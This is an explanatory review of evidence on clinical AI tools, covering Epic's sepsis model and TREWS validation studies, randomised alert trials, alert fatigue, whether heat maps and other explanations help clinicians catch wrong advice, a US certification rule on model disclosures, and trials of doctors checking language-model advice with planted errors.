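More than half of US hospitals and health systems use electronic record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes from data in the patient's record. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

The University of Michigan's hospitals used a threshold of 6, and researchers there tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

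Of the 6,971 patients flagged, 843 had sepsis, or about one in eight (a positive predictive value of 12%). The study's estimate for a policy of one alert per patient was higher, at 15 flagged patients per case, presumably because the study counted fewer alerts as successes. If clinicians reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would need to make 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis developing in the next four hours.

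Many of the correct alerts also came too late to help. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. By that measure, clinicians had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have improved.

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, the university's health policy institute, the study's lead said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not clinically meaningful.

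Epic replied that its system had helped save thousands of lives, and that Michigan's low threshold was bound to produce false alarms. But the threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself suggested. EHRIntelligence describes another validation in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many sepsis cases and detected the rest later.

### Predictions made before clinicians had acted

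*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model's predictions followed clinicians' actions. The study used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospitals, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and gradually restricted which predictions counted. The strictest test counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a sign of poor oxygen supply.

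| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about one alert in 20 was for a patient who developed sepsis. About one in 20 of all patients developed it, so the alerts did no better than picking patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already ordered them. A nurse who saw that score could mistake the doctor's suspicion for new evidence.

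The strictest test may be a little harsh, because doctors also order lactate tests and fluids for reasons other than suspected sepsis. Prediction also gets harder with less data. A simple model that Kamran and colleagues built without using clinicians' orders fell to an AUC of 0.51 in the same test. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations using the model in other workflows had published positive results.

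Results elsewhere vary widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis is also hardest for clinicians to identify in those hospitals.

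### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The update therefore seems to have largely fixed the original model's main fault.

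False alarms are still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, so clinicians would see roughly four to eight flagged patients per true case. For sepsis within the next 12 hours, there were 21 to 35 alerts per true case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The study also can't show how often clinicians become less vigilant when no alert comes, because it counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If the software gave no alert and the doctors never suspected sepsis, the patient was counted as not having it.

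### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

Johns Hopkins researchers developed a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which does not use antibiotics as an input. A clinician who receives an alert can open a page that shows the reasons for it and record whether the patient has sepsis. Staff at five Hopkins hospitals used TREWS from 2018.

Roy Adams and colleagues published results for 6,877 patients with sepsis in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that patients in this study whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other flagged patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%, after adjustment for differences between patients.

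This does not prove that the alert saved lives, because every patient in the comparison had an alert and only the speed of the response differed between the groups being compared. A quick response can also go along with other things that help patients survive. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which may respond slowly to the alert and also give worse care in general. The patients may differ as well, since clinicians confirm textbook cases more readily.

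A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose the alert has no effect, and 10% of patients with typical symptoms die, compared with 20% of those with unusual ones. If 80% of the promptly confirmed patients have typical symptoms, 12% of that group will die. If only 40% of the other patients have typical symptoms, 16% of that group will die. Prompt confirmation would then appear to cut deaths by a quarter. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but only for those the hospitals had recorded. If clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients, the bias could instead make prompt confirmation look less effective than it is.

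*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) says a trial showed that TREWS reduced mortality, but the design of the TREWS study cannot establish this.

### Randomised trials

Trials that randomly assign patients or wards to alerts or no alerts avoid this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of 11 studies of machine learning in emergency care, includes one such trial, run at a single centre in Thailand. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Tarabichi and colleagues had earlier randomised emergency patients at MetroHealth in Ohio, where a warning also went to a pharmacist, and the alert group received antibiotics sooner there too.

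These two trials are better evidence that alerts speed up treatment than the TREWS comparison is, but neither was designed mainly to measure deaths. The TREWS figures imply a fall in mortality from about 17.6% to 14.3%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 1,900 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and more if it randomised whole wards.

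The strongest evidence on deaths comes from a trial of a simpler tool, published in *JAMA* in December 2024. Arabi and colleagues introduced electronic alerts on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alerts used a short bedside score instead of machine learning. After adjustment, the relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. This supports the idea that prompting staff can save lives, but doesn't show that a more complex model would do better.

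### Ignoring alerts

**Alert fatigue** is the tendency to stop responding to alerts because there are too many or most are false. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The paper attributes the low rate to fatigue and workflow as much as to the model's faults.

At the Hopkins hospitals, by contrast, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of flagged patients, 73% within three hours. TREWS flagged about four patients for each true case, which gave staff more reason to look. Hopkins also trained staff and ran a pilot at each site before the full launch, so accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference. Even there, clinicians were less likely to respond promptly if there were many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Emergency department staff and people who had recently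 used the system were more likely to respond.

An ignored alert doesn't always harm the patient. At Michigan, 78% of the sepsis patients the model caught received timely antibiotics anyway. The harm falls on the few whom clinicians had not already recognised as septic, and a clinician who habitually dismisses alerts can't easily tell which patients those are.

### Following false alarms and relying on silence

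The Hopkins records also allow a rare estimate of how often clinicians catch the AI's errors in routine care. This table covers the 28,243 flagged patients for whom a clinician recorded an evaluation. The researchers later judged from the records which of these patients had sepsis.

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,230 | about 7,620 |
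| No sepsis | about 5,260 | about 15,370 | about 20,620 |

Clinicians rejected about 75% of the false alarms and about 29% of the correct alerts. They were more likely to reject a correct alert when the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, and during evening and night shifts. Some of these are the cases in which an alert would be most useful.

These rates are approximate because the researchers' definition could misclassify some patients. For example, a patient whose infection was treated early enough to prevent the organ damage that the definition requires would count as a false alarm. Some rejected alerts may also have been premature rather than wrong. Clinicians who accept a false alarm do not always give unnecessary antibiotics. The Hopkins researchers said they had no good way to measure over-prescription, so this harm is plausible but largely unmeasured.

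There is even less evidence on whether clinicians become less vigilant when no alert comes. At Michigan, about 40% of the sepsis patients the model missed did not receive timely antibiotics. That is about 680 patients, or 27% of everyone with sepsis. These figures don't show whether clinicians would have acted sooner without the software. A trial could test this by comparing treatment times for unflagged sepsis patients on wards with and without the system.

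### Experiments with treatment advice

Other software recommends how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis and what dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have tested how intensive care doctors respond to such advice.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians make decisions on real past cases with AI recommendations. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it, but many "negotiated", following one part while rejecting or delaying another. For example, a doctor might accept the advice on vasopressors but hold back the fluids. A count of accepted and rejected outputs would miss this.

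Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both treatments for patients presented on a computer. Seeing the AI's suggestion significantly changed the doses they chose, but this doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

A team at Imperial College London built a more realistic test, with a mannequin, a researcher playing the bedside nurse, and both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. According to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors changed their prescription after seeing the AI's recommendation in 46% of 228 trials. Their initial prescriptions varied widely even though they had the same information. Such variation makes errors harder to catch, because a dose has to be well outside the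 usual range before it is clearly wrong.

The largest of these experiments is the most encouraging. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions with imperfect AI advice. Always following the advice would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions, but physicians who saw simple recommendations chose it in 56.3%. Even if they followed every good recommendation, they must have corrected at least 36% of the bad ones. Physicians who saw less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. This goes against the FDA's concern that a specific answer discourages independent thought, though written cases with no patient waiting are an easier setting than a ward at night.

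### Which sepsis tools the FDA has authorised

The FDA regards sepsis alerts as devices, partly because clinicians have too little time to review the basis for them. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. The software estimates sepsis risk for patients whose doctors already suspect an infection.

The FDA cleared a version of TREWS on 30 April 2026 as the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, almost 14 months after receiving the application. Bayesian Health (2026), which sells the device, calls it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. According to the FDA (2026), the device is for "adjunctive use" and must not be the sole factor in assessing whether a patient has sepsis. Its use therefore relies on clinicians' judgment, and in the Hopkins data clinicians accepted a quarter of the false alarms and rejected more than a quarter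 of the correct alerts. Medical Device Network reports that the company used the *Nature Medicine* study to secure clearance, so some of the supporting evidence comes from the comparison of prompt and slow responses.

Hospitals had been using such software for years before any of it was cleared. TREWS had run at Hopkins since 2018. If Bayesian Health is right that it was first to get clearance, Epic's model, which also monitors patients continuously, had not been cleared by then either. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The Michigan researchers attributed the model's rapid spread to loose federal regulation and to how easily hospitals could switch it on within their record system.

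Without FDA review, hospitals have to test the software themselves, as Wong and colleagues recommend. They found that the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its clinicians would have had fewer false alarms to dismiss, but the software would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

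## Do explanations help clinicians spot wrong advice?

Much of the regulation described so far is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Criterion 4 makes this assumption part of US law by calling for makers to disclose enough for an independent review. The errors a clinician could notice depend on what the software shows. A tool for treating pneumonia, for example, could show any of the following.

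| What the clinician sees | Example | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence behind the advice | The guideline that recommends an antibiotic, and the patient details that match it | The software used an old test result or applied the wrong rule |
| A description of the model | The hospitals and patients in the training data, with accuracy figures | The patient is unlike anyone in the training data |
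| An explanation of one output | A heat map that colours the part of the X-ray that most affected the result | The software relied on something irrelevant, such as a label on the film |

Researchers have mostly tested explanations of single outputs, and often heat maps.

### Biased models in hospital diagnosis

The most direct test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

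Each clinician assessed two patients without AI as a baseline and six with an AI model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and another for COPD when the X-ray was blurred. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heat maps as well. The biased models' heat maps often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned clinicians.

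| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

With the heat maps, clinicians recovered only about two of the 11 points they had lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so even at the upper end, more than a third of the loss would remain.

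The experiment may make the biases look harder to catch than they would be on a ward. A doctor who used the same tool every day might notice that it diagnosed heart failure in every heavy patient, whereas each clinician in the experiment saw only three biased results. Hospital clinicians are also less expert at reading X-rays than radiologists, who might have found the heat maps more suspicious. But hospital clinicians are the intended users of many such tools, and they had the patient's history and test results in front of them.

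In other experiments, too, explanations added little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In their own study of sepsis treatment, explanations did not significantly change how closely doctors followed the AI.

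### Advice labelled as AI or human

Even if explanations don't help much, labelling advice as AI-generated might make clinicians more cautious. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor assessed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system and the rest as coming from an experienced radiologist.

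Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but the other doctors did not. Both groups still made significantly worse diagnoses when the advice was inaccurate, whether or not it was labelled as AI. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors failed to reject the wrong advice on either X-ray.

A follow-up from the same group, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, added marks to the X-rays showing where the finding was. Accuracy was highest when the advice came with both the marks and an AI label, and doctors who were not radiologists gained most. However, all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the marks help doctors spot wrong advice.

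In *Care to Explain?*, published in *Radiology* in 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice, some of it wrong, and one of two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant part of the X-ray, while others saw a typical example of the disease for comparison. When the AI was right, physicians who saw the box were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw the example. When the AI was wrong, the box didn't help, and both groups did badly, at 23.6% with the box and 26.1% with the example.

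### Why heat maps can mislead

Many heat maps come from a method called Grad-CAM. A neural network turns the X-ray into a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a pattern it has learned. Grad-CAM calculates how much each grid raises or lowers the score for a disease, weights the grids accordingly, adds them up, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the X-ray as colour. The grids often have only 7 by 7 cells, so one cell can cover a patch of the chest about five centimetres wide.

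The colours therefore show which patches mattered to the score, but not what the network detected in them. In a 2020 study of hidden failures in medical imaging AI, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined software that detects a collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The software had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A heat map would probably colour the correct side of the chest whether the software had responded to the lung or to the tube. A radiologist could take this as confirmation, although the software would be much less reliable for untreated patients.

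In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that when an explanation leaves the basis for an output unclear, people tend to assume it matches the reason they would have had. They conclude that explanations cannot yet justify trust in an individual output, and that regulators and hospitals should rely on thorough testing of the software.

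Heat maps can also be inaccurate. Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays in 2022 and found that all located abnormalities less precisely than radiologists did. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some methods produced similar-looking maps even after the researchers replaced the network's learned settings with random ones.

### The case for explanations

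People who defend explanations point to faults that explanations have exposed. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables in patients' records. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was among the strong predictors, so the model could misjudge patients if religious visiting patterns changed. The article also cites DeGrave and colleagues, who used heat maps and related methods to examine AI that detected COVID-19 on X-rays. They found that it relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the images.

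These are good reasons for developers and hospitals to use explanations. But in each case researchers were studying a model across many patients, with time to look for a pattern. Finding the same fault in one patient's result is much harder for a doctor. The priest example is more promising for clinicians, because a doctor who saw "priest's visit" in a list of reasons would immediately know that something was wrong, which a coloured patch of lung would not reveal.

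Defenders of AI explanations can also argue that the experiments used crude ones. Some doctors in Nagendran's study commented that the AI's reasons did not seem physiologically plausible. Clinicians might trust better explanations more, but the software would also attach them to its wrong answers. To help clinicians spot bad advice, explanations have to be less convincing when the advice is worse, and few studies test whether they are.

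Clinicians' opinions of explanations don't show whether the explanations help. The review of imaging studies describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust, but the survey could not show whether the heat maps improved their decisions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2025) recorded where intensive care doctors looked while they prescribed for simulated patients. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they looked no longer at the explanations beside them. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they had looked at them.

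### Uncertainty, citations and written reasoning

A tool can also show how uncertain its advice is, which helps clinicians decide which cases to check most carefully if the AI's errors are mostly in the cases it marks as uncertain. Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and marks 200 as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. The 800 unmarked cases contain the other 40. If clinicians normally catch 30% of errors, and the display raises this to 50% in the marked cases but lowers it to 10% in the others, they will catch 34 errors instead of 30. They would catch 42 if they checked the unmarked cases as carefully as before.

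Evidence from clinicians suggests this is a real danger. Readers in Tschandl's study followed the AI more often when its confidence appeared high, and radiologists in Agarwal's study did worse when the AI gave middling probabilities, which signal doubt. Few studies have directly tested how showing the AI's uncertainty affects how often clinicians catch its errors.

**Cited sources** let clinicians check a language model's claims, as they can check the evidence behind a guideline, but a model may cite a real source that does not support its claim. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the sources given. Even for a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, about 30% of individual statements lacked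 support. Clinicians who see a link but do not open it may trust the statement more for no good reason.

The most encouraging result is for **written reasoning**. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of language model output: a diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Across 2,020 case assessments, radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the comparison.

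Spitzer and colleagues think the model's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. This is plausible because a radiologist can check a sentence such as "the lesion has a smooth border" against the scan. But the main results measure overall accuracy, which would also rise if the reasoning only led radiologists to accept more of the model's correct answers.

Written explanations did not protect members of the public from wrong advice in Xu and colleagues' skin diagnosis experiments. One model chose the diagnosis and another wrote the explanation, so the text could justify the diagnosis but could not show how the first model had reached it. Doctors resisted the wrong explanations better, perhaps because testing each statement takes expertise.

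### The federal rule on source attributes

Between 2025 and 2026, a US rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) required many software companies to describe their models to clinicians. ONC sets the standards for certified electronic health record systems. Hospitals need a certified system to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, and 99% reported having one in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

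From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with its certified record, such as a sepsis score, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. They covered:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use, users and patients;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data it was trained on;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
- plans for monitoring and updating it.

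Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the requirement did not cover tools that customers built themselves or added from outside the certified product. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label and said it could reveal whether a tool might be biased, for example by showing which patients the training data represented.

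In December 2025, ONC proposed withdrawing the requirement. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the whole proposal, which covered many other standards, drew more than 6,400 comments, and that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support rules unchanged.

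ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule published on 28 October 2026, adopted the withdrawal. It drops 14 certification standards instead of the proposed 34, but removes all the source attributes, for both predictive and guideline-based tools, along with the risk management duty. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026. ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in later rules, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

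One reason was that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to developers' reports described in National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. This is weak evidence because it comes from the companies that had to pay for compliance, but it is plausible. A nurse who has just received a sepsis alert is unlikely to stop and read about the training data.

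The Nonalgorithmic blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) replies that the list was mainly for the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, not for clinicians. It argues that these committees will now get the information only if they ask for it in a contract. Hospital and clinician groups also objected that the change moves the work of vetting AI onto healthcare providers.

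ONC's reason also casts doubt on a policy of the FDA, which is in the same department. The FDA still lets some decision support software avoid review because clinicians can read much the same information. If they rarely open it, Criterion 4 protects less than it appears to.

### Which disclosures have evidence behind them

There is no good evidence that any of these disclosures helps clinicians catch more errors when deciding about one patient. The evidence is clearest against heat maps, because Jabbour and colleagues directly measured their effect when the model was wrong. Written reasoning is the most promising, based on Spitzer's trial, but regulators could not rely on it until a trial reports results separately for cases where the model was wrong.

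The evidence behind a guideline should be the easiest explanation for doctors to use, because it exists independently of the software and they can check it against the patient. Goddard and colleagues' review favoured giving information over recommendations, but physicians in the largest sepsis experiment made worse choices when the advice was less prescriptive.

General descriptions of a model may work as well as explanations of its outputs. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw the AI's advice with either its general performance, the features behind the result, or similar examples. All three groups detected about 60% of infections, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule, so the gain seems to have come from the advice itself.

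Descriptions have a better record when institutions use them. The Michigan researchers could challenge Epic's claim about its sepsis model because the company's information sheet included a figure and the researchers had tens of thousands of records to compare it with. A clinician responding to a single alert could not make that comparison.

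## Do doctors catch the errors of language models?

Most of the software described so far gives the clinician one thing to judge, such as a score, a box on an X-ray or a suggested diagnosis. A language model produces paragraphs, which are harder to check for several reasons.

Language models write equally fluently whether they are right or wrong, so doctors can't detect errors from the style. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites evidence that a language model's explanations can influence whether clinicians accept its advice, and recommends evaluating persuasiveness separately from correctness. Columbia DBMI reports that in Xu's skin experiments, doctors deferred to the model particularly strongly when they saw its explanation before forming their own opinion.

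Like drafted X-ray reports, text from a language model can be wrong in many places or leave something out. A summary of a hospital stay might mention a scan that nobody ordered, and the doctor has to look up each fact separately.

Finally, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Developers can reduce this variation, but a small change in the doctor's wording can still change the answer. A nurse may learn that a particular alarm goes off too easily when a patient has a fever, but a language model's mistakes are less predictable.

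### Planted errors in diagnosis

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to measure how doctors respond when a language model gives them bad advice. It ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The doctors made the final diagnosis, and three physicians who did not know who was in which group scored the doctors' reasoning.

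*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported that doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors. The paper first appeared as a preprint, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026.

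These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. That figure probably overstates how well the doctors caught errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the rest may have avoided errors only because they never saw them.

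The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than with none. The course was not enough to protect doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. Real tools should also be wrong much less than half the time. But because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, the result measures how well doctors check AI advice, and it should stay relevant longer than a count of GPT-4o's own mistakes.

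*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later preprint, tested a possible remedy with a newer model. In the study, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

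This is better evidence for showing uncertainty than most of what the previous section covered, but the method works only if the other models detect the error. That may be easy when a researcher has created the error by altering a correct answer. Models can also give the same wrong answer, a problem that *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) addresses. The traffic light would then signal to the doctor that the wrong answer is reliable.

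*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how often doctors catch errors that nobody planted. Physicians judged the output of two models, one of which could use tools and show its steps. With the other model, 67 of the outputs they trusted (27.4%) were wrong, and 37 of those they distrusted (52.9%) were right. That means about 100 outputs were wrong, and the physicians distrusted 33 of them. They made significantly fewer mistakes of both kinds with the model that used tools. Saying they trust an answer is not the same as treating a patient based on it, but a study of a more routine task also found a catch rate of about a third.

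### Drafted replies to patients

Some US health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. The doctor reads the draft, edits it and sends it. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues simulated this with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor handled 18 messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

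In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each reviewed four flawed AI-generated drafts and missed the errors in 66.6% of them on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

The study is small and covered only replies that began as drafts, so it doesn't show how many errors the doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves. It also can't show how often current models make such errors. But it measures how well doctors check a draft, and they did badly.

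*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real clinics used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used before sending them. Editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean catching its errors, though, and these studies often measured the length of the message or how much of the text had changed. A doctor who rewrote the greeting but left a wrong dose in place would count as having edited the draft.

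One study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* examined 10,679 replies. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits, which suggests they were checking the content. A Dartmouth-led 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations also found that drafts could add editing work, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.

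### AI-written notes

The evidence that checking works is stronger for medical notes, though it comes mainly from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that listen to consultations and write them up, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition is designed to transcribe every word, so a mistake often leaves a phrase that makes no sense, whereas a language model selects what to include and writes fluent sentences even when it leaves something out.

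The review reports that serious errors in AI-written notes persist even in simulations, and that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Checking also takes time. In simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing, and the easiest way to save time would be to read less carefully.

### Trials that measure the benefit

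Language models can also improve doctors' decisions, and most trials are designed to measure this. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early trial, randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors gave the final answer. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

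The trial scored the doctors' overall reasoning and did not measure how they handled GPT-4's wrong answers. The gap between the doctors' 76% and GPT-4's 92% suggests that they failed to use many of its right answers. The researchers proposed that doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results are out of date.

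Later trials found more benefit from using AI. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors in a second trial by Goh's group scored higher on decisions about patient care when they used GPT-4, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors saw the AI's opinion first and others gave their own first. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. If doctors had reliably corrected the AI's errors without adding their own, they should have beaten it.

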